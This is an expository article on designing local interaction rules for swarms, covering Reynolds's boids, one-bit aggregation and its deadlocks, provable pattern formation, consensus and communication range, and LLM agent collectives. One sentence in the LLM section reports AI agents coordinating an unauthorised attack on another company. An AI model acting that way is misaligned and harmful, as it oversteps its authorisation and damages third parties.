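# Designing local interaction rules that keep agent collectives predictable

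## Local rules and emergent behaviour in swarms

In engineering, a swarm is a large group of fairly simple machines or programs that completes a task without a leader and without any member knowing the state of the whole group. Each unit follows its own rule and reacts to what is nearby. The model is the insect colony. Şahin (2005) points out in *Swarm Robotics* that army ants organise raids and termites build large mounds without a central mechanism to coordinate them. Engineers want to build machines that work this way and to predict what they will do. Prediction is difficult because engineers program only the individual units, and the group's behaviour results from many units reacting to one another. One remedy is to limit what each unit may sense, communicate and do, and then check that the limited rule still produces the desired group behaviour.

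### A local rule at work

A local rule sets a unit's next action from its own state, what it senses nearby and the messages it receives. As a function:

$$a = f(s, N, M)$$

Here $s$ is the unit's state (such as its position and whatever it remembers), $N$ is what it senses in its neighbourhood, $M$ is the set of messages it has received, and $a$ is its action. If the rule involves chance, $f$ gives a probability for each possible action. The unit has no other information, so it cannot use the group's size or shape unless a neighbour passes that information along.

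The best-known example comes from computer animation. Craig Reynolds wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of every bird, so Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave each simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in order of priority:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match the velocity (heading and speed) of nearby flockmates.
3. Stay close to nearby flockmates.

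A boid counts as "nearby" if it is inside a sphere centred on the boid responding to it, whose sensitivity falls off with distance. Two numbers, the sphere's radius and the exponent of the falloff, therefore define the neighbourhood. The third rule steers a boid towards the average position of its neighbours. This pull is weak deep inside the flock, where neighbours on every side put the average position close to the boid itself, and strong at the edge, where all the neighbours lie to one side.

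Each rule produces an acceleration in some direction, and these accelerations can conflict. Reynolds first averaged them, which worked tolerably well until two pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out. The boid then flew nearly straight on, possibly into a wall. He then switched to a strict priority order, in which the program adds the accelerations one after another until their lengths add up to the boid's maximum acceleration, and trims the last one to fit. For example, if the maximum is 1 and collision avoidance, velocity matching and flock centring produce accelerations of length 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the program applies all 0.7 of the first, only 0.3 of the second and none of the third.

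In the formula, $s$ is the boid's position, orientation and velocity, $N$ is the positions and velocities of the boids around it, and $M$ is empty, since boids send no messages. Yet boids that start near one another soon fly as a flock, all heading roughly the same way. An earlier version did worse because it pulled every boid towards the centre of the whole flock, which made the members of a widely scattered flock all converge there at once. Reynolds concluded that the motion people recognise as flocking depends on each animal having a limited, local view.

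### Properties of the whole group

Flocks that follow Reynolds's rules settle on a common heading and split around obstacles, though the rules contain no reference to the flock's heading and no instruction to split. Both are emergent properties, meaning properties of the whole group that no single unit's rule specifies. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) similarly reserves "emergent" for order that neither the individual robot's program nor a central controller prescribes. Such order need not be surprising, since it can be designed for. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) observes that people who simulate complex systems tend to discover emergent behaviours by playing with the rules, whereas swarm engineers choose the behaviour first and then design rules to produce it.

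An engineer's requirements for a swarm are usually either safety properties or liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that no two robots ever collide, or that the swarm never splits into parts that have lost radio contact. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that all the robots gather in one place. A single recorded collision disproves the claim that the robots never collide, but no finite recording can disprove the claim that they eventually gather, since they might do so after it ends. A useful swarm needs both kinds of requirement, because robots could meet a ban on collisions by never moving.

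Whether a group can meet such requirements depends a good deal on which units can influence which others. The interaction graph represents this as a network whose nodes are units and whose links are possible influences. In Reynolds's flock, a link runs from one boid to another whenever the first is inside the second's sphere, so the graph changes as the boids move. If two flocks drift far enough apart, no links remain between them and they move independently. Links can arise through changes in the environment as well as through messages and direct sight. For example, a robot that moves an object can change what another robot does on finding it later. Researchers call this kind of influence stigmergy.

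### Where swarm engineering came from

Two works introduced "swarm engineering" as a new idea, five years apart. The earlier is a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology. Kazadi (2000), in *Swarm Engineering*, complained that most research on swarms started from a set of local rules and asked what the group would do, which gave one-off results that were hard to carry over to new tasks. He proposed to work in two steps. The engineer first finds a "swarm condition", a condition on the units which guarantees the group's task if the units meet it. The engineer then writes any behaviour that meets the condition, and several quite different robot designs may qualify. (His own definition of emergent behaviour excludes whatever results from direct design, which is a little awkward in a thesis about getting group behaviour on purpose.)

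Kazadi applied this to three problems, with uneven success. He derived a formal condition for gathering scattered objects into one cluster, but he had no general theory for robots that track an odour to its source, only an understanding of when a swarm would help. He also had a condition for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities), but random fluctuations upset it and he had to devise a way round them. Kazadi conceded that there is no general method for the first step.

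In 2005, Şahin defined swarm robotics as the study of how to design many relatively simple, physically embodied agents so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from local interactions among the agents and with their surroundings. The approach was attractive because insect colonies keep working when individuals fail, adapt to different tasks, and function over a wide range of sizes. He listed five criteria. The robots should be autonomous. There should be many of them, or at least the method should scale to many (he thought most researchers would accept 10 to 20 as a swarm). They should fall into a few groups of identical robots. Each robot should be relatively incapable of doing the task alone, or inefficient at it. And the robots should have only local and limited sensing and communication, because coordination through a global channel tends to break down as the group grows. He allowed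 a global channel for loading a common program onto all the robots, but not for coordination. He offered these criteria as yardsticks and warned against treating them as a checklist.

Winfield, Harper and Nembrini (2005) also introduced the term, in *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering*, published in the same volume of workshop papers. They asked how anyone could assure that a complex system built on swarm principles is dependable, and tried to map the analysis, design and testing processes used for conventional safety-critical systems onto swarms. By 2013 the ambition had widened to the whole life of a system. Brambilla and colleagues (2013), in a review also called *Swarm robotics*, described swarm engineering as an emerging discipline that seeks systematic procedures for everything from modelling and design to verification, operation and maintenance. They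 classified existing work in two ways, by its methods of design and analysis and by the collective behaviour it produced. Progress since then has been uneven, and twelve years later *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* still finds general design principles lacking.

### From the group's goal to the unit's rule

Running a simulation shows how a group behaves under a given rule, but the result can be hard to predict beforehand. Reynolds's flocks were completely deterministic, so the same starting positions gave the same flight every time, but he still did not know how a new run would go. He enjoyed the surprises, but less so when a deadline was near.

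The engineer has to work in the opposite direction, from a goal to a rule, and can't do that by running a simulation. The goal is usually stated in terms that no unit can sense. In Kazadi's example, robots must gather pucks from several clusters into one cluster, anywhere. To follow the instruction "carry pucks from the small clusters to the large one", a robot would need to know where all the clusters are and how big each one is. Kazadi restated the goal as a net flow of pucks into large clusters and out of small ones. This describes what happens at each cluster, which let him derive a condition on the single robot. Finding the restatement took insight into this particular problem.

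Trying out rules until one works is also impractical. A unit that can distinguish 10 situations and has 4 possible actions has $4^{10}$ possible deterministic rules, about a million. With one bit of memory, it has 20 combinations of situation and memory, and for each it can choose from 8 combinations of action and new memory, which makes $8^{20}$ rules, or about $10^{18}$. Small changes in a rule can also have large effects. Reynolds's flock bounced as if on springs when he made attraction and repulsion grow in proportion to distance, but it moved smoothly when he made them fall with the square of the distance.

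Local rules that work in nature can work less well in robots. Starving slime-mould amoebae gather in groups of 10,000 to 100,000 cells by releasing a chemical and following it. Şahin reported that experimenters found it very difficult to get even tens of robots to gather using sound or light. He suspected that the medium caused the difference, because a chemical stays in the environment for a while, unlike sound or light.

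### What a designer can limit

The limits available to a designer correspond to the parts of the formula $a = f(s, N, M)$:

- Sensing determines what goes into $N$. Reynolds's radius is a limit of this kind.
- Communication determines what goes into $M$: how far messages travel, how often units may send them and how much each one may contain.
- The interaction graph determines which other units can affect $N$ and $M$ at all. A designer can fix it in advance, so that each robot listens to two particular neighbours, or let it follow from the range of the sensors and radios.
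- Memory determines how much of the past $s$ can hold. At the extreme, a unit forgets everything between one step and the next.
- The repertoire of actions determines which values $a$ can take. Reynolds capped the speed and acceleration of his boids.

Each of these limits leaves fewer behaviours to check, but may also remove something the group needs for its task. None of them requires the individual units to be simple. Şahin's criterion that robots be "relatively incapable" judges them relative to the task, and he states explicitly that it does not restrict the complexity of their hardware or software.

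### Two meanings of "predictable"

Calling a swarm predictable can mean that a stated property is guaranteed to hold in every run, from every permitted starting position. It can also mean that engineers can forecast the distribution of outcomes, for instance that the robots gather within ten minutes in 95% of runs. A swarm can be predictable in one sense but not the other. If engineers accurately forecast that one run in twenty ends in a collision, the swarm is predictable in the second sense, but they cannot guarantee that its robots will avoid collisions. Even when they can guarantee this, they may not be able to forecast where the robots will be in ten minutes.

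Forecasts and guarantees also need different evidence. Repeated trials support forecasts, but they provide a guarantee only if they cover every case. If 300 independent runs pass without a collision, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of runs under the same conditions end in one. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judge testing and simulation alone insufficient to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly. They look to mathematical techniques such as model checking, which automatically searches all behaviours of a formal model for violations of a stated property. The resulting guarantee holds for the model and applies to the real robots only as far as the model describes them accurately.

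### When the unit is a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a lot of text, that continues whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools, memory and a task. In each pass, the model reads the text so far and writes a message or a command, and the surrounding software carries out any command and adds the result to the text. Several agents that can write to one another, or to the same files, form a collective, and the formula still applies to each of them. The state $s$ is the agent's task and stored text, $N$ is what it reads through its tools, $M$ is the messages from other agents, and $a$ is its next message or command.

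The difference is in the rule $f$. Reynolds could write his in three lines with a handful of parameters. An LLM agent's rule is the model itself, billions of numbers set by training rather than by hand, and its input is free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible messages of 100 tokens, and changing one word, such as "now" to "not", can reverse the agent's next action. Many systems also pick each token partly at random, so the same text can lead to different actions.

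A designer can still limit what such an agent reads, which agents it receives messages from, how much it may send, what it remembers and which tools it has, because software outside the model can enforce these limits. Nobody yet knows in general whether such limits make the group predictable, in either sense, when no one can write down the rule the agents follow within them, or how much useful work the limits prevent. The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI agents coordinated an unauthorised attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, as CBS News (2026) reported in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* In that headline, "swarm" means any group of AIs working towards a shared goal, which is much looser than Şahin's definition because it doesn't require sensing or communication to be local.

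## Restricting what each unit can sense

A rule has to give an action for every reading that a unit's sensors can produce. Suppose a unit has no memory, senses $b$ bits and can take any of $a$ actions (with $a$ now standing for the number of actions). It can distinguish $2^b$ readings, and a deterministic rule picks one action for each of them, so the number of possible rules is

$$a^{2^b}$$

A unit with four actions and one sensed bit has $4^2 = 16$ possible rules. With eight sensed bits it has $4^{256}$, or about $10^{154}$, because each additional bit squares the number. An engineer can take 16 rules one at a time and look, for each, for a proof that it works or a case in which it fails. Nobody can do that for $10^{154}$. (A single 100-token message to an LLM agent can carry more than 1,500 bits, so even a very limited view leaves too many rules to list.)

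However, the formula counts only rules, and a group's behavior under a rule also depends on how its members start out. Robots with a one-bit sensor can still start anywhere and face any direction, so there are infinitely many starting arrangements to consider.

### A controller made of four wheel speeds

In *Self-organized aggregation without computation* (2014), Gauci, Chen and colleagues made robots gather using one sensed bit and no memory. The robots were e-pucks, which are round, 7.4 cm across and have a wheel on each side. The bit is 1 if another robot is directly ahead, at any distance, and 0 otherwise, so a robot cannot tell how far away the other robot is or how many others there are. Because the robot has only this bit and no memory, its controller is four numbers: a left and a right wheel speed for when it sees nothing, and another pair for when it sees a robot. Each speed runs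 from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards).

To find good values, Gauci and colleagues tried 21 settings for each speed, which gave $21^4 = 194{,}481$ controllers. They ran each controller in 100 simulations of 180 seconds with 10 robots, and scored it by how scattered the robots were, giving more weight to later moments. The best controller was (−0.7, −1, 1, −1). A robot that sees nothing reverses clockwise around a circle of radius 14.45 cm, taking a little over eight seconds per lap. When it sees another robot, it spins clockwise on the spot until it no longer sees one. In the search, the more obvious rule of driving straight towards any robot in view performed worse.

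The rule works because each spin changes where the next circle lies. Suppose that one robot runs the controller and the other stands still. Let $d$ be the distance from the centre of the moving robot's circle to the stationary robot, $R$ the radius of the circle and $r$ the radius of the stationary robot. After each sighting and spin, the new distance $d'$ satisfies

$$d'^2 = d^2 - 4Rr$$

With $R = 14.45$ cm and $r = 3.7$ cm, each sighting reduces $d^2$ by about 214 cm². The robots count as gathered when $d$ falls to 21.85 cm, the distance at which they can collide. Starting from $d = 50$ cm, they gather in at most ten laps, which take less than a minute and a half.

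Gauci and colleagues proved that a moving robot always reaches a stationary robot or a stationary round cluster. They also gave a proof for two moving robots, solving some of the equations numerically. They had no proof for larger groups, whose clusters push one another in ways they could describe only qualitatively.

Larger groups also clustered reliably. In simulations of 100 to 1,000 robots, in steps of 100, all 100 runs at each size ended in a single cluster. Gauci and colleagues then ran 30 trials with 40 physical e-pucks in an arena of 4 m by 2.25 m. After 15 minutes, the largest cluster contained all 40 robots in 27 trials and 39 robots in two others. In the remaining trial, the robots had split into groups of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes after a restart. On average, the largest cluster held 98.6% of the robots.

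Such limited sensing has drawbacks. Gauci and colleagues suspected that robots with more information or computation would gather faster. A robot that senses only one bit also cannot tell when the task is finished, so the robots keep searching and using energy after they have all gathered.

The sensor also has unlimited range, so it is far from local in Şahin's sense. Gauci and colleagues assumed unlimited range because they could prove that no controller of this kind guarantees gathering when the range is limited. To prove this, they sorted wheel speeds into four behaviours (standing still, spinning, moving forwards and moving backwards), which gives the 16 combinations counted above. For each combination they found a starting arrangement in which every robot is linked to the rest through neighbours within range, yet the group never gathers. The hardest case was a robot that spins until it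 sees another and then drives forwards. Three such robots in a row, each just within range of the next, can fail to gather if the middle one sees the right-hand one first and drives towards it. The left-hand robot then has nobody in range and spins forever.

Limiting the robots' sensing range did little harm until the range became quite short. With 100 simulated robots in a 10 m square, performance hardly changed when the range fell to 30% of the square's diagonal. At 10%, the robots ended almost as scattered as if they had never moved.

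### Deadlock

Daymude, Harasha and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* that for every group of more than three robots, there is a starting arrangement from which the group never gathers. Earlier results had suggested that the controller always works, since thousands of robots had gathered in simulation without a failure.

In this arrangement, the robots stand in pairs, back to back and touching, with the pairs side by side and a gap between them. All the robots face outwards along parallel lines, so none of them sees another. Each tries to reverse, but its partner pushes back just as hard, so neither moves. Their sensor readings therefore stay at 0, and because a robot without memory always responds to the same reading in the same way, they remain stuck indefinitely. The robots also cannot sense that they are stuck. If the number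 of robots is odd, one group must contain three robots that block one another. The argument applies to every controller that reverses in a clockwise circle when it sees nothing, whatever it does on seeing a robot.

Nobody had seen this deadlock because it needs an exact balance of forces, and physical robots slip and collide unevenly, which lets them push past one another. Daymude and colleagues therefore added noise to simulations of 10 to 100 robots. Random pushes of up to 5 newtons barely changed the average time to gather, and pushes of up to 20 newtons lengthened it slightly. With stronger pushes, many runs failed to finish within the 300-second limit. The robots still gathered when up to 5% of their sensor readings were wrong, but more slowly. As the error rate rose further, nearly all runs eventually timed out. Gauci and colleagues had found much greater tolerance of sensor errors,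 but they let their robots run for 1,800 seconds, which probably explains part of the difference.

Noise matters even more in a simplified version that Daymude and colleagues built on a triangular grid. This version has no slipping or bumping, so the robots often deadlock, and only deliberate errors free them. Gathering was quick and reliable when 10% to 25% of readings were wrong, and slow above or below that range.

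More sensing did not reliably help. Daymude and colleagues widened the robots' line of sight into a cone and proved that this helps one moving robot reach a stationary one faster. In simulations of larger groups, a narrow cone still helped, but with a wide cone the robots saw another robot most of the time, which kept them spinning.

Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, proved that no choice of the four wheel speeds removes the deadlock for every group size. They distinguished six kinds of movement, which gives $6^2 = 36$ types of controller, and found a failing arrangement for each type. For example, if robots drive forwards when they see another, pairs that start face to face and touching stay locked together, and separate pairs never meet.

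Steinberg and Solovey also found a gap in the proof for two moving robots. The proof had stood for about ten years, and Daymude and colleagues had repeated it as established. It assumes that two robots whose circles are close enough will meet, when they can instead follow each other around the same circle, always out of each other's sight. In simulations of two robots from 10,000 random starts, the controller failed in 4.24% of cases. Steinberg and Solovey proposed a replacement that provably works for two robots, in which each robot spins on the spot until it sees the other, then drives straight ahead.

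Steinberg and Solovey proved that robots placed at random in a large enough area have a positive probability of never gathering. The result holds for a family of controllers that includes Gauci's, and for any even number of robots from four up. Their lower bound on this probability shrinks exponentially as robots are added, so it is compatible with the long run of successes in simulation. The proof assumes that robots never slip and that their sensors and motors are free of noise.

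Noise may not always make the robots gather. Steinberg and Solovey also tested a ring of outward-facing robots around a single robot, using a version of Gauci's controller with a tighter circle. The outer robots reverse into one another and jam, while the middle one always sees another robot and spins forever. Neither noise in the wheel speeds nor slippage made gathering certain, and gathering generally became less likely as the ring grew.

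The rule behind these problems fits in one line. Its shortness made the search and the impossibility proofs possible, but did not guarantee how the group would behave. The rule did allow quite good forecasts of how often the robots would gather under the conditions of the experiments.

### Proving a pattern from local states

A designer can get guarantees by choosing the rule with a proof in mind. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2018) does this for robots that have to arrange themselves into a given shape. The robots are identical, have no memory and no leader, do not communicate and do not know their own positions. In the main version, each robot senses which of the eight surrounding grid positions hold a neighbour. This gives it eight bits of input, which allows too many possible rules to search them all.

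Coppola and colleagues instead started from the completed shape and listed the eight-bit readings, or local states, that robots have in it. A robot in one of these desired states stays where it is. Any other robot makes a random move from a list of safe ones, if it has any.

Safety here means that no robots collide and that the swarm never splits. Three conditions together guarantee both:

- Only one robot moves at a time.
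- It moves only in directions that it can sense, and never into an occupied position.
- After the move, it and all its former neighbours are still connected to one another.

The designer enforces the last two by deleting every unsafe move from the list. Some robots then have no moves left, and the proof has to treat them like robots that chose to stay.

The liveness property is that the swarm eventually forms the shape from any connected start. Its proof needs more:

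1. The desired shape is the only arrangement of that number of robots in which nobody moves. In any other arrangement, at least one robot is therefore free to move.
2. From any local state, a robot can get to every desired state through its own moves and those of its neighbours.
3. The swarm always returns to a situation in which some mobile robot could leave without disconnecting its neighbours from one another, unless it has already formed the shape.
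4. Such a robot can travel to every open position around its neighbours.
5. When it arrives next to a robot that was staying put, that robot becomes free to move, unless other robots surround it.

The third condition rules out swarms in which the robots at the ends are all in desired states and the only mobile robots are in the middle, where they cannot leave without splitting the swarm. Such a swarm would move among the same few arrangements forever. When all five conditions hold, some sequence of moves always leads to the desired shape, and robots that choose their moves at random will eventually reach it. The proof gives no upper limit on how long this takes.

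Checking conditions 2 to 5 requires only the local states and the possible changes between them, so the work does not grow with the swarm. The first condition concerns the whole group, so checking it becomes harder as the swarm grows. If there are 20 local states in which a robot stays put, a swarm of 9 robots can combine them in about 6.9 million ways and a swarm of 20 in about 69 billion, not counting the ways to arrange them in space. Coppola and colleagues discard impossible combinations early, but this part of the method is still limited by state-space explosion, as model checking is.

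The proof also relies on assumptions about the robots and the shapes. The robots must start connected, sense accurately and be able to tell whether a neighbour is moving. They must also share a compass direction, because otherwise a robot cannot distinguish a local state from the same state rotated. A shape may fail the third condition if a robot in it has only one neighbour, as at the end of a line. If the shape does fail, the swarm might still succeed, but the method does not guarantee it.

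Simulations on a grid agreed with the proof. A triangle of four robots, a triangle of nine and a hexagon of six each formed in all 100 runs under the basic rule. Coppola and colleagues then removed some of the permitted moves, which made the triangles form much faster. The change also made some of the hexagon's local states unreachable, and the hexagon never formed, as the second condition predicts.

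They next simulated robots moving in continuous space, each acting on its own schedule. The robots formed the small triangle in all 50 runs and the large one in 49 of 50. In the failed run, two robots out of each other's view moved at about the same time, and the swarm split. This broke the requirement that only one robot moves at a time, which robots cannot fully enforce when they sense only their neighbours. These runs also used one of the faster rules, which does not meet the fourth condition, so the liveness proof did not cover them.

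### One parameter for gathering and spreading out

Coppola's robots choose their moves at random, but the proof relies only on which moves are possible. A designer who also sets the probabilities can calculate what the group will look like in the long run. *A Markov Chain Algorithm for Compression in Self-Organizing Particle Systems* (Cannon, Daymude and colleagues, 2016) does this for simple units called particles on a triangular grid, where each position has six neighbours. A particle senses which adjacent positions are occupied and communicates only one bit, which shows whether it is moving. The aim is compression, which means that the particles gather so tightly that the group's boundary is short.

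At each step, a random particle considers a random adjacent position. If that position is empty, the particle counts the neighbours it has now, $e$, and the neighbours it would have there, $e'$. Local checks rule out any move that would split the group or open a hole in it. Otherwise, the particle moves with probability

$$\min(1, \lambda^{e'-e})$$

where $\lambda$ is a bias that the designer sets. With $\lambda = 4$, a particle always accepts a move that keeps or increases its number of neighbours. It accepts the loss of one neighbour a quarter of the time, and the loss of two one time in sixteen.

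In the long run, once any holes have closed, these probabilities make the chance of finding the group in a given arrangement proportional to $\lambda^E$, where $E$ is the number of adjacent pairs of particles. For $n$ particles without holes, $E = 3n - p - 3$, where $p$ is the length of the boundary. Favouring neighbours therefore also favours a short boundary, although no particle can measure the boundary.

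Cannon and colleagues proved two results about the long run, each of which holds except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the number of particles grows:

- If $\lambda > 2 + \sqrt{2}$ (about 3.41), the particles gather, and the boundary is at most a constant multiple of the shortest possible one.
- If $0 < \lambda < 2.17$, they spread out, and the boundary is at least a constant fraction of the longest possible one.

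Particles are biased towards having neighbours whenever $\lambda$ is above 1, but the group still spreads out when $\lambda$ is between 1 and 2.17 because there are far more straggling arrangements than compact ones. Each extra unit of boundary divides an arrangement's weight by $\lambda$, but many more arrangements have the longer boundary. Compact groups become typical only when $\lambda$ is large enough to outweigh this difference in number. A designer who considered only a single particle would probably have set the threshold at 1.

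Neither result settles what happens when $\lambda$ is between 2.17 and about 3.41, and neither gives a time by which the group will have gathered. Cannon and colleagues started 100 particles in a straight line with $\lambda = 4$ and showed good compression after five million steps, or about 50,000 turns per particle.

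## Restricting how far and how often units communicate

Robots can gather or form a shape with few messages or none. Other tasks require units to pool what they have sensed, as when sensors have to agree on an average temperature. For these tasks, the designer has to choose how far messages travel and how often units send them. More communication usually speeds up agreement, but it can also stop a group from changing its decision, so the best setting often lies between no communication and every unit hearing every other.

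### Agreement by averaging

In the simplest model of agreement, each unit holds a number and keeps replacing it with a weighted average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. If $x(t)$ is the list of all the numbers after $t$ rounds, then

$$x(t+1) = Wx(t)$$

where row $i$ of the table $W$ contains the weights that unit $i$ gives to each unit, with zeros for those it cannot hear. Suppose the units form a ring, and each gives weight 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each of its two neighbours. A unit at 20, between neighbours at 16 and 28, moves to 21. The average over the whole ring never changes, and all the units converge on it.

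The eigenvalues of $W$ determine how fast they do so. Any disagreement is a sum of patterns that each round merely multiplies by a fixed factor, and these factors are the eigenvalues. The largest is 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all units agree. The second-largest, $\mu$, belongs to the disagreement that fades most slowly. For this ring with $n$ units,

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

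and cutting that disagreement tenfold takes $\ln 10 / (-\ln \mu)$ rounds. With 10 units, $\mu$ is about 0.905 and it takes 23 rounds. With 100 units, $\mu$ is about 0.999 and it takes about 2,300, because the number of rounds grows roughly with the square of the number of units. The slowest pattern is a single wave around the ring, high on one side and low on the other. Each unit then has almost the same value as its neighbours, so averaging with them changes very little. If everyone averages with everyone, $\mu$ is 0 and all disagreement disappears in one round.

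Shorter range does not necessarily mean less traffic, either. If each unit broadcasts once per round, the ring of 100 needs about 230,000 broadcasts for its tenfold reduction, whereas the fully linked group needs 100 to finish. (Each of its units does have to receive 99 messages in that one round, over a channel that reaches the whole group.)

All this favours linking everyone, as long as the numbers to be averaged do not change in the meantime.

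### A swarm that has to change its mind

In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) studied robots that had to agree on the best of several sites and revise their decision as sites appeared, disappeared and changed in quality. Such a swarm could watch a forest fire and pick where firefighters are needed most.

The study used 50 Kilobots, small robots that move at about 1 cm per second and send infrared messages up to about 10 cm, in an arena one metre square. An overhead system supplied virtual sites and sensors. A robot within 20 cm of a site could estimate its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a typical error of 0.1. The robots did not know in advance how many sites there were or where they were. Each could remember one site and its estimated quality.

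The voting rule has four parts:

- Every half second, a robot committed to a site broadcasts that site's location, with a probability equal to its estimate of the site's quality. The message does not include the estimate.
- Every two seconds, the robot picks one message at random from those it has received. If the message names a different site, the robot drops its own choice and starts "polling".
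- A polling robot sends no votes. It heads for the site named in the latest vote it has picked, and on reaching a site it estimates the quality, commits and starts voting.
- Committed robots wander at random. A robot that comes across a site it judges better than its own may switch to it, with a probability equal to the new site's estimated quality.

The last part is the "compare" rule. Under the alternative "resample" rule, the robot skips the comparison and has a small fixed probability of considering any site it comes across. This requires less of the robot, but the swarm adapts more slowly.

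Talamali and colleagues tested whether robots that were all committed to a site of quality 0.6 would switch to a new site of quality 0.8 that appeared at the start of the test. They compared the normal 10 cm communication range with a virtual range that let every robot hear every other. They ran 100 simulations and six physical trials for each range, and counted a run as a success if on average more than 80% of the robots supported the new site during the last ten minutes. Every run succeeded with the short range, but the robots could not adapt reliably with the swarm-wide range.

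In a longer demonstration, also repeated six times, the short-range swarm moved to the new site, returned to the old one when the new one disappeared, and moved again when the two remaining sites swapped qualities.

### How a majority suppresses a better option

Suppose that one robot has found the better site while the other 49 still support the old one, and that everyone hears everyone.

1. The discoverer votes more often than any other single robot, since 0.8 is more than 0.6. But each of the others also receives votes from 48 supporters of the old site. A vote picked at random therefore has less than a 3% chance of naming the new one.
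2. The discoverer picks a vote too, and every vote it receives names the old site. It drops its discovery at the next update.
3. On average, it has unsettled between one and two other robots by then. They start polling, but now all the votes they hear are for the old site, so they go back to it.
4. If a polling robot does head for the new site, it cannot vote until it gets there, which can take a minute. During that time, further votes can turn it back.

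With a 10 cm range, by contrast, a robot has only about 1.5 others in range if the 50 robots are spread evenly. When the discoverer meets a single supporter of the old site, the size of the majority makes no difference, because each receives only the other's votes. The one that votes more often is more likely to win the other over. The discoverer also spends some time out of everyone's range, where no other robot can change its opinion.

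Talamali and colleagues described this with a formula that ecologists use for how many prey a predator catches. In the version where robots switch sites directly instead of polling first, $A$ robots supporting a site of quality $q$ win over the $B$ robots on the other side at a rate proportional to

$$q\,A\,\frac{cB}{1 + cB}$$

Here $c$ grows with the area that a robot's messages cover. If $c$ is very small, the fraction is close to $cB$ and the rate is $qcAB$. The product $AB$ is the same for both sides, so only quality matters, and the new site leads 0.8 to 0.6. If $c$ is very large, the fraction is close to 1, because votes compete to be read and extra listeners no longer help. The rate is then $qA$, which is 0.8 for one discoverer and 29.4 for the 49 others. Without further discoveries, the new site gains ground only when at least 22 of the 50 robots already support it.

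At short range, the full model has one stable outcome, in which the swarm agrees on the better site. As range or density increases, a second stable outcome appears, in which the swarm stays with the old site. The usual model assumes an infinitely large swarm and lacks this second outcome, so it doesn't predict that the swarm can get stuck on the old site.

The model also predicts that a swarm needs a larger improvement to leave a good site than to leave a poor one. Simulations showed the same emergent property.

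The effect does not depend on the details of the voting rule. It also appeared with direct switching, and when robots adopted their neighbours' most common vote rather than a random one. Talamali and colleagues conjecture that it occurs in any voting system where the chance of adopting an opinion rises less than proportionally with its share among the neighbours.

Very short ranges also caused trouble. In simulations, adaptation slowed down when robots rarely met, and it was fastest at an intermediate range.

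Contact can interfere with decisions in other ways. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of congestion among robots that have to choose the better of two sites. Robots can block one another's movements, and the beliefs they pass on can conflict, depending on the communication range and how recent and accurate the beliefs are.

### Slow recruits and slow sensing

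The fourth step in the explanation suggests that a long communication range does harm because new supporters take so long to start voting. Talamali and colleagues could not test this properly because travel time and traffic determined the delay. Aust, Talamali and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Benefits of Limited Communication and Slow Sensing in Collective Monitoring*, removed the travel. They simulated 50 Kilobots that had to agree on the more common colour on a floor of blue and yellow tiles. All the robots began committed to blue, although yellow was more common (in the hardest case, nine blue tiles for every ten yellow). A newly recruited robot had to sample the floor to estimate how common its new colour was, and it voted more often as evidence for that colour accumulated.

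When robots took 15 samples four seconds apart, a recruit needed a minute to complete its estimate, and longer communication ranges again made the swarm less likely to adapt. This effect gradually disappeared as sampling became faster. A well-connected swarm can adapt when recruits complete their estimates quickly, because each new supporter recruits others before the majority converts it back.

Quick sampling caused a different problem in sparsely connected swarms, which adapted within the 40-minute runs only if the robots sampled slowly. Slow sampling gives better estimates, which partly explains this result. When Aust and colleagues instead gave the robots estimates whose error did not depend on sampling time, sparse swarms adapted at any sampling speed if there was no error, but if errors were large, they adapted only when recruits were slow to spread their new opinion. Aust and colleagues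 could not explain this mathematically because their model leaves out noise, and they did not test it on physical robots.

The designer therefore needs to know how fast and how accurately the robots sense before choosing the range. A message budget, which caps how many messages, bits or tokens a unit or group may send in a given time or task, can also do harm. In Talamali's swarm, robots learn about a site's quality from one another only through the number of votes for it. If a budget held every robot to the same low number of votes, supporters of the 0.8 site and the 0.6 site would vote equally often, and the votes would no longer favour the better site. Budgets for LLM agents, usually counted in tokens, also need to be checked for what information they remove.

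### How many neighbours to listen to

In *Optimal Network Topology for Responsive Collective Behavior*, Mateo, Horsevad and colleagues (2018) studied how the number of neighbours affects a group's response to a disturbance. They used a continuous-time version of the averaging model, in which each agent moves towards the average of its neighbours. One agent, the "leader", ignores the rest and swings back and forth at a fixed frequency. It is like a fish that changes course because it has seen a predator, while the others follow only what their neighbours do. They measured the response as roughly the number of agents that follow the leader.

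Their main example was a ring of 2,048 agents, each linked to its $k$ nearest neighbours. If the leader moved very slowly, linking everyone gave the best response. Faster leaders required fewer links, and above a certain frequency two neighbours were best. In between, the best number for a large ring was approximately

$$k^* = 1.56\,\omega^{-0.56}$$

where $\omega$ is the leader's frequency relative to the rate at which an agent responds to its neighbours. This gives about 20 neighbours at $\omega = 0.01$ and about 6 at $\omega = 0.1$, whatever the size of the ring. In other networks the best number also fell as the frequency rose, but it did not follow the same formula. On a two-dimensional grid, for example, it jumped straight from everyone to the minimum of four.

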